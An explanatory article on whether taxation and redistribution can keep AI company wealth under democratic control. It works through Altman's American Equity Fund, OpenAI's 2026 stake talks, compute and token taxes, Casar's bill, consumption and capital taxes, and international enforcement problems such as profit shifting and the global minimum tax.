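# Can taxation and redistribution keep AI company wealth under democratic control?

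## What did Sam Altman propose, and what problem was it meant to solve?

Plans to tax and share out the wealth of artificial intelligence (AI) companies start from a forecast that transformative AI would move national income from workers to the owners of companies, land and other assets. Transformative AI means AI that can do most or all economically valuable work, and so change the economy as much as the industrial revolution did. The part of national income that goes to workers is called the labour share, and the part that goes to owners is called the capital share. If the labour share fell as forecast, workers would lose bargaining power as well as wages, and governments would lose the taxes they collect on those wages.

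Sam Altman is chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. In the March essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Altman (2021) proposed that the United States tax companies and land and pay every adult citizen a yearly dividend, and he gave figures for the plan. Since then, he and OpenAI have moved towards less specific ideas, and by the summer of 2026 the company was discussing whether to give some of its shares to the US government.

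### The taxes at risk

A tax base is the thing a government charges a tax on. For the US federal government it is mainly people's pay, as the U.S. Treasury's *Monthly Treasury Statement* (2026) shows for the first ten months of the fiscal year:

| Federal receipts, October 2025 to July 2026 | Billions of dollars | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Individual income taxes | 2,369 | 53% |
| Social insurance (payroll) taxes | 1,523 | 34% |
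| Corporation income taxes | 293 | 7% |
| Customs duties | 154 | 3% |
| Everything else | 147 | 3% |

The top two lines make up 87% of receipts, but that share somewhat overstates the dependence on wages, because individuals also pay income tax on dividends, capital gains and business income. Withholding is a better gauge, since most of it comes from paychecks. Withheld taxes made up $2,228 billion of the $3,320 billion that the government collected from October to April, or about two-thirds, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *Monthly Budget Review* (2026).

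The Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* compares a worker who earns $100,000 with an AI system that produces the same value. The wage is subject to income tax and to both the employer's and the employee's payroll tax. The AI's output is at first subject only to corporate tax on the profit left after deductions. At current US rates, the federal tax would be roughly $28,000 on a single person's wage and $21,000 on the AI's output, if the whole $100,000 were taxable profit. Taxable US profit would usually be lower, because the company deducts what it spends on chips and electricity, competition may force it to pass the saving on to customers, and it may report the profit in another country. Shareholders may owe more tax later, when they receive dividends or sell their shares.

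The erosion of the tax base is still a forecast. According to the Congressional Budget Office, income and payroll taxes together brought in $132 billion, or 5%, more from October to April than a year earlier. Receipts can keep growing until employers stop hiring, so this rise doesn't rule out future erosion, but it does mean that the problem isn't yet visible in the federal accounts. Brookings' *Future tax policy* is suitably cautious in saying that the base of wages and salaries "may shrink dramatically", at an uncertain speed and scale.

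### Three tests of democratic control

Replacing lost revenue is one thing and governing the companies is another, though people call both of them democratic. Altman has drawn a similar line himself. In an interview that Business Chief's *Why OpenAI thinks AI Investment Could Reshape the Economy* quotes, he separated shared access to AI from "a voice in where it is all going to go", and thought both important. Wealth needs the same separation. An arrangement puts AI company wealth under democratic control, in the full sense, if it passes three tests:

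1. The public receives a share of the wealth.
2. Public institutions can change what the companies do.
3. Voters can revise the arrangement without the companies' consent.

These can exist separately. A company that voluntarily sends every household a cheque shares its wealth but gives up no power. A regulator that can block a dangerous product has power over the company without paying anyone. An ordinary corporate tax raises public money, and Congress can change the rate without the companies' consent, but paying the tax does not oblige a company to build anything differently.

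### How the American Equity Fund would work

Altman called his scheme the American Equity Fund and offered it "in the spirit of a conversation starter". Each year, every company above a certain valuation (he leaves the threshold open) would pay an equity tax by giving the fund shares worth 2.5% of its market value. Private landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of their land in dollars. The fund would distribute the dollars and shares to all citizens over 18, who could spend the money on education, healthcare, housing, a new business or whatever else they wanted.

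Altman thought the easiest way for a company to pay would be to issue new shares. If a company with 1,000 shares outstanding creates about 26 more and gives them to the fund, the fund holds 2.5% of the company. No cash leaves the business. The existing shareholders bear the cost, because each of their shares now represents a slightly smaller part of the company. If the company does this every year for ten years and the original owners buy no shares back, they end up with about 78% of it.

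Altman gave two reasons for taking shares in companies instead of taxing their profits. First, companies can disguise profits, defer them or move them offshore, whereas the value of a share depends on what the whole company is worth. Second, citizens who owned a piece of every large firm would want the whole economy to do well, just as Amazon's shareholders want its share price to rise. The first reason is stronger, because a fast-growing company can be worth a great deal years before it reports a taxable profit, and a profits tax would collect nothing from it during that time.

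Citizens who want share prices to rise may oppose a safety rule that would lower them, which complicates Altman's argument from incentives. He partly concedes this in a parenthetical remark about needing strong government leadership to balance the desire for higher stock prices against the environment and human rights. He also does not say who would vote the shares. If they are distributed in small amounts to 250 million people, many of whom will sell, the votes will end up scattered or back with large investors. The fund would share wealth, but it would not give public institutions any more power to change what the companies do.

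Altman took the idea for his land tax from Henry George, a nineteenth-century American economist who argued that land gains value mostly from what other people do around it, such as building railways and opening shops. Since the owner did not do that work, it seems fair for society to take some of the gain.

### The sum

In 2021, Altman estimated that US companies were worth about $50 trillion and privately held land, excluding buildings, about $30 trillion. He assumed that both would double in a decade, to $100 trillion and $60 trillion, but that the tax would lower these values by 15%, since investors pay less for an asset that is taxed every year. That leaves $85 trillion of companies and $51 trillion of land.

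2.5% × ($85 trillion + $51 trillion) = $3.4 trillion a year

$3.4 trillion ÷ 250 million adults = $13,600 each

Altman estimates the dividend at about $13,500 per adult. Land supplies 37.5% of it, although people remember the plan as a tax on AI. Only the land tax is paid in dollars, so each adult would receive only about $5,100 in cash. The other $8,500 would arrive as shares, which people would have to sell before they could pay the rent with them. Those shares would come from every large firm, including supermarkets and oil companies. A 2.5% tax on AI companies alone would raise far too little to fund this dividend. The estimate is also slightly too high, because it applies the tax to the entire stock market although the plan exempts smaller companies.

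Without the doubling, at 2021 values and with the same 15% fall, each adult would get $6,800, half the projected dividend. Altman would reply that the dollar figure matters less than what the money buys. His title refers to Moore's law, the observation that chips became twice as powerful for the same price about every two years. He imagined housing, food and education halving in price at the same pace. But he also wrote that US housing, healthcare and higher education had been getting more expensive, and that redistribution alone "won't work if these costs continue to soar".

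A larger gap is that the fund pays out what it collects, so none of the $3.4 trillion goes towards pensions, hospitals or defence. Altman suggested that most other taxes could perhaps disappear over a long period. But the federal government is currently taking in money at a rate of about $5.4 trillion a year, and money paid to citizens as a dividend cannot also replace the payroll tax. The plan makes sense as a way to support households that lose their wages, but to make up for the Treasury's lost wage taxes as well, it needs either a higher rate or a smaller dividend, unless citizens are to buy for themselves much of what the state now provides. Altman seems to have been open to that, since he expected government-funded industries to come under pressure as people chose their own services.

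### Safeguards and admitted weaknesses

To stop companies from avoiding the tax by moving offshore, Altman proposed a test based on the percentage of revenue they earn in America. Taxing only public companies would encourage firms to stay private, so private firms with more than $1 billion in annual revenue would build up a tax bill, payable in shares, for a limited number of years until they went public. Firms that stayed private for a long time could pay in cash. Citizens could not sell, pledge or borrow against their future payments, because otherwise people who needed money would sign away their dividends and the wealth would concentrate again.

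Altman thought a bigger problem than the offshore one was that companies could reduce their tax by paying money out to shareholders instead of reinvesting it. The 2.5% tax applies to a company's market value every year, so money kept in the business adds to the bill each year until it is paid out as dividends. He offered no solution. He was also unsure whether assessors could value land separately from the buildings on it, and suggested taxing the two together at a lower rate if they could not.

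The safeguard most relevant to democratic control is a constitutional amendment setting the allowable range of the tax, which Altman wanted "to prevent people from consistently voting themselves more money". Congress could impose the fund without any company's permission and could move the rate within the range. Going outside the range would take two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Altman defended this as protection for growth, since he thought the rate should be much smaller than companies' average growth rate. (Doubling in a decade means growing about 7% a year, so a 2.5% rate is already about a third of that.) But the amendment would also limit voters, including those in a future economy that nobody in 2021 could describe.

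Altman proposed phasing in the tax to soften the shock, with the full 2.5% rate applying only once GDP (gross domestic product, the value of everything a country produces) had grown 50% from the day the law passed. He noted that the last such rise had taken 13 years. At that pace, the full rate would not apply by the tenth year, the year for which he calculated the dividend. His calculation is consistent with the phase-in only if AI speeds up growth, as he was confident it would.

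### From a fixed rate to a negotiation

In an earlier blog post, *American Equity* (2017), Altman suggested giving every adult citizen an annual share of US GDP, starting at a few hundred dollars and rising to a total of 10–20% of GDP once GDP per head had doubled. He feared that automation would by default "concentrate wealth (and therefore power) in a tiny number of hands". He was vague about funding, mentioning equal tax rates for capital and labour and the eventual replacement of some aid programmes. The 2021 essay proposed a specific tax and replaced the share of GDP with shares in companies.

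Altman later suggested "universal basic compute" as an alternative to universal basic income (UBI), a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone. Quartz describes it as an allocation of AI tokens (the small units of text that companies use to bill for AI) that citizens could spend, sell or donate. By July 2026, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026), he was arguing that a public financial stake in OpenAI was the best way to share AI's gains.

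In April 2026, OpenAI published *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), a set of ideas it calls "intentionally early and exploratory". The tax passage, quoted in Angelo (2026), *Sam Altman’s big pitch to fix the big AI mess*, says policymakers could raise taxes on top capital gains, corporate income or "sustained AI-driven returns". It says they could also explore taxes related to automated labour, a phrase broad enough to cover a levy on AI use or on chips. OpenAI gave no figure for the corporate tax, which Lichtenberg (2026), in *Sam Altman and Vinod Khosla agree*, took as a sign that the company knew the political risks.

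OpenAI also proposed a public wealth fund, a publicly owned investment fund whose returns go to citizens or the budget. In the passage Futurism quotes, OpenAI leaves it to lawmakers and AI companies to decide together where the fund's starting money would come from. The companies would therefore help decide what they owe, whereas in 2021 Altman wanted a law to fix the contribution at 2.5%.

Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, whom Lichtenberg quotes, dismissed the whole document as "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism". That may be too harsh, since OpenAI wrote, in a line highlighted by The Decoder, that the gains might concentrate in "a small number of firms like OpenAI", and it has since paid outsiders to examine its ideas. OpenAI's *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026) lists 14 grants, including one to the Tax Foundation, a think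 tank, to study how AI could shift the balance of public revenue. But the grants total $1 million in cash plus up to $1 million in credits for using OpenAI's models, and the results are not due until 2027.

Meanwhile, the idea of a government stake had advanced faster than the research. Altman first pitched one to the Trump administration in early 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*. That August, the government took 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel in exchange for grants. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) reported that in June 2026 President Trump was talking about voluntary stakes in AI companies, while Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a compulsory one-time 50% tax, paid in stock. Trump's former AI adviser, David Sacks, opposed government stakes, according to Ma's *Former AI czar calls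 Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* (2026).

Then, at the start of July, news broke that OpenAI might give the government a 5% stake in the company. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) quoted a person familiar with the talks who called them "very preliminary". OpenAI hoped other AI labs would give similar stakes, and the shares could go into Trump accounts, which are government investment accounts for children, or into another vehicle. Altman's stated motive was to give Americans more of AI's upside. A discussion in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* raised friendship with Trump and government contracts as possible, more self-interested motives.

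At OpenAI's valuation of the time, $852 billion, a 5% stake would be worth about $43 billion, or $170 for each of the 250 million adults in Altman's 2021 calculation. That calculation gave each adult $13,600 a year, whereas the stake would be transferred only once. It might also provide no money to spend for a long while, since Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of potential AI stakes* quotes an expectation of no normal dividends "for a very long time". The Next Web (2026) found that it was still unsettled what votes the shares would carry, who would run the fund, and whether Congress would have to authorise it. No agreement appears to have been reached by early December 2026. Even a completed deal would depend on OpenAI's willingness to give, so voters who later wanted 10% would have to ask again or pass a tax.

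Six days before news of the talks broke, OpenAI had delayed the full launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, Tom's Hardware reported. The administration had changed what the company did without owning any of it. If the government held a stake, Axios pointed out, it would have a financial interest of its own when deciding whether to hold back the next model.

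## Which taxes on AI would raise lasting revenue?

Without asking any company for a stake, a government could tax compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI models), tokens, company profits or consumer spending. Taxes on spending and profits look the most durable, because they can capture the gains from AI regardless of which firm or machine produces them. A token tax could start sooner, but at the rates now under discussion it would replace very little of the revenue governments collect from taxes on wages.

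The menu is long. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, lists ten taxes on data centres, two on chips, three on data, ten on AI companies and their products, four on employers who automate, and five general reforms. Many of them are versions of the four taxes in this table:

| Tax base | Who pays the government | Who bears the cost in the end | What it discourages | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
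| Compute | Data-centre operators or chip buyers | AI companies and their customers | Building and running data centres | Electricity, chips or calculations |
| Tokens | AI companies | Mostly customers, unless the seller has profit margins to give up | Using AI | Token counts or invoices |
| Profits | Companies | Mostly shareholders | Investment, unless the tax spares ordinary returns | Company accounts |
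| Consumption | Shops and other sellers | Shoppers | Working in order to spend | Sales records |

### Compute

Most US proposals to tax compute would tax data centres. In August 2026, Representative Andrea Salinas introduced a bill to charge large data centres 1 cent per kilowatt-hour of electricity. She expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. That is about 0.03% of federal receipts.

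A tax on the electricity used for AI would be simple to collect because utilities already meter electricity. Separating that electricity from the rest of a data centre's use would be harder. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) gives the example of a search engine, whose results indirectly generate data for training AI models. It is unclear whether the electricity behind a search counts as AI use.

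A tax on calculations would avoid that question only if someone could tell AI calculations from others. Its base would also shrink as AI became more efficient. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, imagine a company that learns to produce the same 1,000 tokens with half the calculations. Its tax bill halves, although the output can replace just as much human work.

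A compute tax high enough to matter would also slow data centre construction. Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, compares it to taxing ladders to protect people who climb trees without them. He would rather make ladders cheap and tax the coconuts they help people pick. The economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagree, as TaxProf Blog reports. Economists usually oppose taxes on machines because machines make workers more productive, but Trammell and Patel argue that advanced robots and AI undermine this reasoning. Albrecht replies that the reasoning holds until robots have completely taken over. Much of this dispute is about timing, and Albrecht's argument is stronger on today's evidence, since most workers still use AI as a tool.

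### Tokens at the point of sale

A token tax is charged on the use of AI models, either per token or as a percentage of the price. Irwin and colleagues favour a percentage. At a rate of 10%, an AI company would owe the government 10 cents on every $1 of tokens it sold. The tax would go to the government of the country where the customer is, so Greece or Argentina could collect it when its residents use an American model, and the company could not avoid it by moving its data centres. AI companies with revenue below some threshold would pay nothing.

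Counting the tokens is difficult. The same sentence makes a different number of tokens in different languages, and in different models. Only the AI company can see how its model produced an answer, so it could under-report the count. It could also quietly serve a cheaper model than the one it declares, or leave out the hidden tokens that a model produces while reasoning towards an answer. Irwin and colleagues therefore want the cloud company whose computers run the model to act as auditor, in three stages:

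1. **Black-box audit.** The cloud company checks the reported count against its own usage logs, without looking inside the model.
2. **Norm-based tax.** If that check fails, the AI company pays according to the average number of tokens for that type of model and language. An independent commission would keep the averages up to date.
3. **White-box audit.** If there is no reliable average either, outside auditors examine how the model generates its tokens.

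Irwin and colleagues say nobody has yet solved the technical problems of the first two stages. That leaves white-box audits, which they meant as a last resort because these audits expose companies' intellectual property. Audits of sales also can't detect a firm that downloads a free model and runs it on its own chips, because it buys no tokens. The paper suggests looking for such firms through an international register of advanced chips and monitoring built into the hardware.

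Much of this machinery matters less for a percentage tax than the paper implies. If the tax is 10% of the bill, the tax office mainly needs the bill, as it does for any sales tax. It needs token counts when the tax is a fixed amount per token, or when there is no market price to tax, such as when a company uses its own model in its search engine.

Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the American Action Forum, a think tank, doubts that anyone can define the unit to be taxed. "What counts as one robot?" he asked in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), and he thought a token no easier to define. A tax on revenue avoids that problem, but someone has to decide which revenue comes from AI. If a $30-a-month office software package includes an AI assistant, the seller will say that the assistant accounts for very little of the $30.

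### A fixed charge or a percentage?

The investor Mark Cuban has proposed a token tax, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The Case for an AI Token Tax* (2026). Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his firm was willing to pay 10% on its token use, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a 3% tax on revenue from model use. Both figures appear in Osmonbekov (2026), *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*.

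The choice between a fixed charge and a percentage matters because token prices have been falling. Suppose a million tokens cost $5. A fixed charge of 50 cents per million is then a 10% tax, but if the price drops to 50 cents, the same charge becomes a 100% tax. A 10% tax would raise 50 cents per million tokens at the old price and only 5 cents at the new one, so use would have to grow tenfold to keep revenue level.

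As AI gets cheaper, its use might grow enough to sustain revenue from a percentage tax. In the nineteenth century, William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal, because steam power became cheap enough for new uses. But a government that relies on a percentage tax would lose revenue if AI use grew more slowly than prices fell.

A tax that sounds small can also be large relative to the price of what it taxes. Tom Steyer, while running for governor of California, proposed "a fraction of a cent for every unit of data" that large AI companies process, without naming the fraction. If the unit were a token and the fraction a hundredth of a cent, the tax would be $100 per million tokens, or 20 times the $5 price in the example.

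### Casar's bill

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) on 6 August. It would charge large AI companies whichever of these two amounts is higher:

- 2% of the market value of the tokens they process
- 3% of their revenue from AI services and from certain deals with affiliated companies

In an interview excerpted by TaxProf Blog, Casar said the second measure, revenue, is there to stop companies from gaming the tax by redefining a token. The revenue measure would usually decide the bill. A company that sells $100 of tokens for $100 owes $2 on the token measure and $3 on the revenue measure. The token measure produces the larger bill only when revenue falls below two-thirds of what the tokens are worth, as it might for a company that gives most of its AI away. So what people call a token tax is for most purposes a 3% revenue tax,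 much like Amodei's.

Those rates apply while unemployment is 5% or less, and they rise when it goes higher. Unemployment is measured by U-4, according to PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, an unofficial summary. U-4 adds to the usual unemployment count people who have stopped looking because they believe there is no work for them. The money would pay for a Work Protection Administration, which would give grants to create jobs in areas such as childcare, housing and infrastructure.

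The trigger would keep the tax low if mass unemployment never came. But U-4 also rises in recessions unrelated to AI, and it would not count a worker who loses a $90,000 job to AI and takes a $40,000 one. Under another clause, a company that uses an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, would pay the tax if it did so "to reduce workforce costs" (Rep. Greg Casar's office, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers*, 2026). That would close part of the gap in Irwin and colleagues' scheme, but the tax office would have to establish why a company installed the model.

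The bill has three co-sponsors, all Democrats. The Speaker referred it to two House committees, and the House does not appear to have voted on it. Unless it becomes law by 3 January 2027, when this Congress ends, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

Casar wants the tax both to slow job losses and to pay for new jobs. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, written for the Tax Policy Center, Gordon and Patel object that these aims conflict, because a tax that sharply reduces AI use raises little money. A tax can still do some of both, since tobacco taxes have cut smoking and raised billions. But at Casar's starting rates, the effect on jobs would be tiny. An employer who replaces a $100,000 salary with $20,000 of AI services would pay at most $600 more.

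The revenue would be modest too. A 3% tax on AI sales would have replaced 1% of the federal income and payroll taxes collected in the ten months to July 2026 only if those sales had reached $1.3 trillion over the same period.

### Consumption first, capital later

Many economists dislike token taxes because businesses buy tokens to make other things, and a tax on an input pushes them towards less efficient ways of working. If a bakery uses AI to plan its deliveries, a token tax makes its bread more expensive and may lead it to go back to routes that use more fuel.

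Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, the economists behind Brookings' *The future of tax policy*, would therefore tax AI services that people buy for themselves and exempt those that businesses use in production. (Korinek is an unpaid adviser to Anthropic.) Their starting point is a limit on what taxes on work can raise, in a formula that Irwin and colleagues reproduce:

maximum labour tax revenue ÷ GDP = (1 − α) ÷ (1 + ε(1 − α))

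Here α is the capital share and ε measures how strongly taxable labour income shrinks in response to the tax. If ε is 0.5, a value chosen only for illustration, labour taxes could raise at most 46% of GDP with a capital share of 40%, whatever the tax rate. The maximum would be 18% of GDP with a capital share of 80%, and 5% with a capital share of 95%.

Korinek and Lockwood argue that governments should rely mainly on taxing consumption while the labour share is falling but people still consume most of what the economy produces. A consumption tax at a constant rate takes the same percentage whether people spend now or later, so it does not penalise saving and investment. If AI systems later start to absorb a large share of resources, for instance by building ever more compute, human consumption would be a shrinking part of the economy, and in their view governments would have to tax the AI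 systems' capital directly. They treat this as a harvesting problem, because whatever the state takes now can no longer grow.

Irwin and colleagues adopt the exemption for businesses, which leaves their token tax fairly small. It would cover a person's chatbot subscription but not the AI that replaces a company's accountants, the kind of use most supporters of an AI tax have in mind. Steyer's campaign promised a tax on "large-scale corporate AI use" that spared consumers. His version would raise more money but harm production more.

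A value-added tax (VAT) avoids the dilemma. Businesses pay it at every stage of production but reclaim what they paid on their inputs, so the whole tax falls on the final sale, whether people, AI or both made the product. About 170 countries have a VAT, but not the United States, where Bloomberg Government expects a new consumption tax to be unpopular. Sean Bray of the Tax Foundation favors extending existing VATs to more digital services over creating a token tax, which he expects companies to pass on to consumers.

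The main argument against a VAT is that poorer households spend a larger share of their income and so pay a larger share of it in tax. Returning the revenue in equal payments can reverse this. Suppose the tax is 10%, and one household spends $30,000 a year while another spends $300,000. They pay $3,000 and $30,000 in tax. If the government then gives each household $16,500, the first is $13,500 better off.

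### Does the token tax fade away?

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, reach a more surprising conclusion: a token tax whose proceeds go to everyone in equal payments would reduce inequality at first and then lose its effect. Their model of the economy is

Y = F(K, G(H, AI))

where Y is output, K is physical capital (including chips and robots), H is human brainwork and AI is software. Physical capital and thinking need each other, because a machine does nothing useful without instructions and instructions do nothing without a machine.

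At first, software's share of income grows. Software ownership is even more concentrated than ownership of other capital, so taxing software can do more for equality than taxing capital in general. But software can spread almost instantly to every available chip. Once transformative AI can do all the thinking, thinking is abundant and hardware is scarce, so hardware's share of income approaches 100% and software's approaches zero. The token tax then raises almost no revenue. If AI can do only some of the essential tasks, software's share still shrinks towards zero, but human workers keep part of the income because their work is still scarce. A tax on capital, including compute, continues to raise revenue in both cases.

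This result assumes that pay roughly follows contribution. The model does not need perfect competition, but it leaves monopoly power unspecified, and the result would not hold under a strong monopoly. If a single company had the only model that could design a new drug, it could charge customers most of what the drug was worth to them, however little another copy of the software cost. Software's share of income would stay high, and so would the revenue from taxing it. This is plausible, since Growiec and colleagues describe AI as a business with winner-takes-most dynamics and natural monopolies. Revenue would fade only if rival models, including free ones, were good enough to force prices down.

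The model's token tax also falls only on software income, whereas the price of a real token includes the cost of chips and electricity. Suppose $4 of a $5 price pays for hardware and $1 for software. If competition eliminates the $1 for software, a 10% tax on the sale still collects 40 cents instead of 50. If chips became scarcer, the token price would rise with their cost. The result is therefore a stronger argument against a tax on software profits than against a tax on AI sales like Casar's. A sales tax would lose revenue mainly if companies stopped buying tokens and ran models on their own hardware.

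Growiec and colleagues prefer taxing capital or giving everyone a share in its ownership. They find that a consumption tax also reduces inequality, but by less, because it falls on wages as well as owners' income. Their model doesn't estimate how long a token tax would remain useful, which could be two years or thirty.

### Profits and capital income

A profits tax would tax a monopolist's gains whether they came from software or chips, but at present it would raise little from the specialist AI companies. Ramzanali writes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax, while five profitable technology giants (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia) received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. When the AI companies become profitable, they will be able to deduct much of their past losses, which will delay the revenue further.

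Some of the gap comes from a rule that lets companies deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they buy it. Senators Mark Warner and Ron Wyden want to end this for data centres. The Tax Foundation's analysts, whom Leddy cites, would keep it and tax the resulting profits. Their argument is economically sound, because an immediate deduction stops the profits tax from discouraging investment, but it relies on the government collecting tax on those profits later.

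A windfall tax targets only exceptional profits. Gordon and Patel agree that it would not discourage AI use, since a company that expects an ordinary return would still invest. They doubt that today's tax system could identify a true windfall, and think it may be years before the tax raises significant revenue.

They would rather tax capital income in general, and they draw on budget scenarios by the economists Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner. The Congressional Budget Office projects that federal debt will rise from 101% of GDP to 175% by 2056. In every scenario, AI lowers the 2056 figure by 39 to 49 percentage points. The largest reduction comes when workers lose jobs and the gains go to the rich, which counts against the expectation that automation will bankrupt the Treasury. However, those scenarios involve millions of displaced workers, not an economy in which AI does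 nearly all the work.

Even in that scenario, the government taxes the new capital income lightly. Gordon and Patel report that debt would end up below its present share of GDP if the government applied ordinary income tax rates. One change they mention is ending "step-up in basis", the rule that cancels the income tax on an asset's rise in value when its owner dies. Under current law, a founder whose AI shares rise from $1 million to $10 billion can hold them until death, and the heirs can sell them the next day without anyone ever paying income tax on that gain.

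## Could states collect from companies that hold the most powerful AI?

None of these taxes raises any money unless a government can pass it and then make the company pay. Sceptics doubt that it can, on the strength of four premises:

1. Companies can move taxable profit abroad, or never report any.
2. Governments undercut or punish one another.
3. Companies and their owners can stop a tax from becoming law.
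4. A government that relies on a company's AI for defence, administration or growth cannot credibly threaten that company.

A company can avoid owing a tax by moving its profits, playing governments off against one another or defeating the legislation. But it could get away with refusing to pay a tax it already owes only if the government depended on its AI.

### Profits that move or never appear

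Profit shifting means arranging a company's accounts so that its profits appear in low-tax countries. A parent company might transfer its software to a subsidiary in a tax haven and have that subsidiary charge the rest of the group for using it. AI suits this method well because a trained model can belong to any subsidiary and needs no factory.

Most of the people who press this point hardest want to tax multinationals more. Tax Justice Network's *The State of Tax Justice 2025* (2025) puts the worldwide loss from corporate tax abuse at $1.7 trillion over six years, with US multinationals responsible for $495 billion. The United States lost $271 billion to its own companies, or about $45 billion a year. Thomson Reuters' *Disclosures show US corporations cut tax bills by billions last year* reports that the FACT Coalition, another campaign group, studied companies that had saved $11.5 billion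 through tax havens and found that US rules against the practice recovered only $3 billion.

These are large sums, but governments still collect most corporate tax. Economists estimate that profit shifting cost governments about 8% of corporate tax revenue worldwide in 2023, up from under 1% in 1975.

Large technology companies also pay little federal tax on the profits they report at home. The statutory rate is 21%, but Ramzanali lists effective federal rates of 7.9% for Alphabet, 3.6% for Meta, 2.4% for Microsoft and 1.4% for Amazon. Microsoft's federal tax breaks for 2025 came to $18.7 billion, the most of the four. Much of the reduction comes from deductions that Congress wrote and could repeal, rather than from tax havens.

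The specialist AI companies have little profit to move. OpenAI reportedly spends well over a dollar for every dollar it earns, and the leading labs do not expect steady profits until about 2029 or 2030, or slightly earlier in Anthropic's case (Wossnig 2026, *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*). This is a good reason not to rely on a profits tax, but states could still tax these companies' sales or share value, since those taxes do not depend on profit.

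### Undercutting and retaliation

In 2021 governments agreed on a global minimum tax to stop countries from competing for multinationals with ever lower rates. It sets a floor of 15% on the profits of large groups in each country where they operate. If an AI company books $100 million of profit in a country that taxes it at 5%, it owes another $10 million, leaving aside an allowance for local staff and equipment. That country can collect the money through a domestic top-up tax. If it doesn't, the parent company's country can, and if neither does, other countries where the group operates can share it.

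On 5 January 2026 negotiators exempted American companies from key parts of this system. Bloomberg Government's *Countries Carve Out US Business From Global Minimum Tax* (2026) called the exemption a major win for them. EY's *OECD releases 'side-by-side' arrangement exempting US multinationals* (2026) explains that neither foreign parent-country taxes nor the shared backstop applies to groups with a US parent. The exemption covers financial years starting in 2026 or later. Weil's *OECD Inclusive Framework reaches agreement on Pillar Two side by side package* notes that countries can still charge their own domestic top-up taxes, which the OECD's *International community agrees way forward on global minimum tax package* describes as "a primary mechanism" for protecting local tax bases.

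The backstop mattered because it made undercutting pointless. A haven had no reason to leave $10 million uncollected if France would collect it instead. With an American group, the haven can undercut again, and only US rules would tax what it leaves uncollected. Those rules recovered about a quarter of the savings in the FACT Coalition's sample, though Congress has since raised the rate on such income slightly. In *The OECD's "Side-by-Side" System Preserves, But Weakens, the Global Minimum Tax*, two of the coalition's analysts, Milin and Georges, still prefer the deal to abandoning the minimum tax. That seems right, since countries that have already adopted a domestic top-up tax would have to repeal it before they could undercut anyone.

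Digital services taxes apply to the revenue a technology company earns from a country's residents, regardless of where the company books its profit. Canada set its rate at 3%. President Trump cut off trade talks over the tax, and on 29 June 2025, the day before companies were due to pay, Canada announced that it would drop it (Department of Finance Canada, *Canada rescinds digital services tax to advance broader trade negotiations*, 2025). Canada formally repealed the tax in March 2026 (Bloomberg Tax, *Canada Officially Rescinds Its Digital Tax As Part of New Budget*, 2026).

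Canada was able to collect the money from Google and Meta, and nothing in this episode suggests that the companies could have refused to pay, but Canada decided that it would lose too much trade. The threat also works less well on larger economies. In June 2026 Trump promised an immediate 100% tariff on the exports of any country with a digital services tax, according to CBS News' *Trump vows immediate 100% tariff if countries levy digital services tax*. The European Union refused to give way, according to Stan (2026), *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*. Canada sends about three-quarters of its exports to the United States, while the EU sends about a fifth of its external goods exports there.

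Wossnig reports that Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, has the opposite worry, that an American token tax would mostly make foreign models more attractive. This is a good objection to a tax that only American providers pay. It is much weaker against a tax charged where the customer is, because a Chinese company selling to a hospital in Ohio would owe it too. Firms that run free models themselves would still avoid the tax.

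### Countries that buy their AI from abroad

Britain, Kenya and most other countries are in a harder position than the United States. A British customer of OpenAI contracts with the company's Irish subsidiary or American parent. The customer deducts the fee from its own taxable profit as a business expense, and Britain doesn't tax OpenAI's profit on the sale. A domestic top-up tax doesn't help Britain, because it applies only to profit booked there.

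To find out which taxes would reach that money, Wossnig built a computer model with 2,000 simulated households, in which every payment by one party is a receipt for another. Over 600 periods, robots take over most routine work and AI takes over nearly all cognitive work. A foreign company owns the AI and charges a licence fee equal to a quarter of what the cognitive part of the economy produces, which comes to about 13% of national output. Wossnig then tried different policies and recorded the results once the economy had settled down:

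| Policy in the model | Revenue from taxes on capital, % of output | Share of the country's capital in foreign hands at the end |
|---|---|---|
| No special tax | 0 | 69% |
| Most data centres located abroad, no special tax | 0 | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5 | 64% |
| 10% digital services tax on AI | 3.7 | 51% |
| 30% tax on the licence fee as it leaves, paid out to residents | 4.0 | 40% |

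Ordinary corporate tax collects almost nothing, because the fee is deductible and competition removes the remaining profit. The robot tax is easy to collect but does not tax the fee. Some governments are paying to attract data centres, but hosting them makes no difference to tax revenue in the long run, because the lasting surplus comes from the model and the brand.

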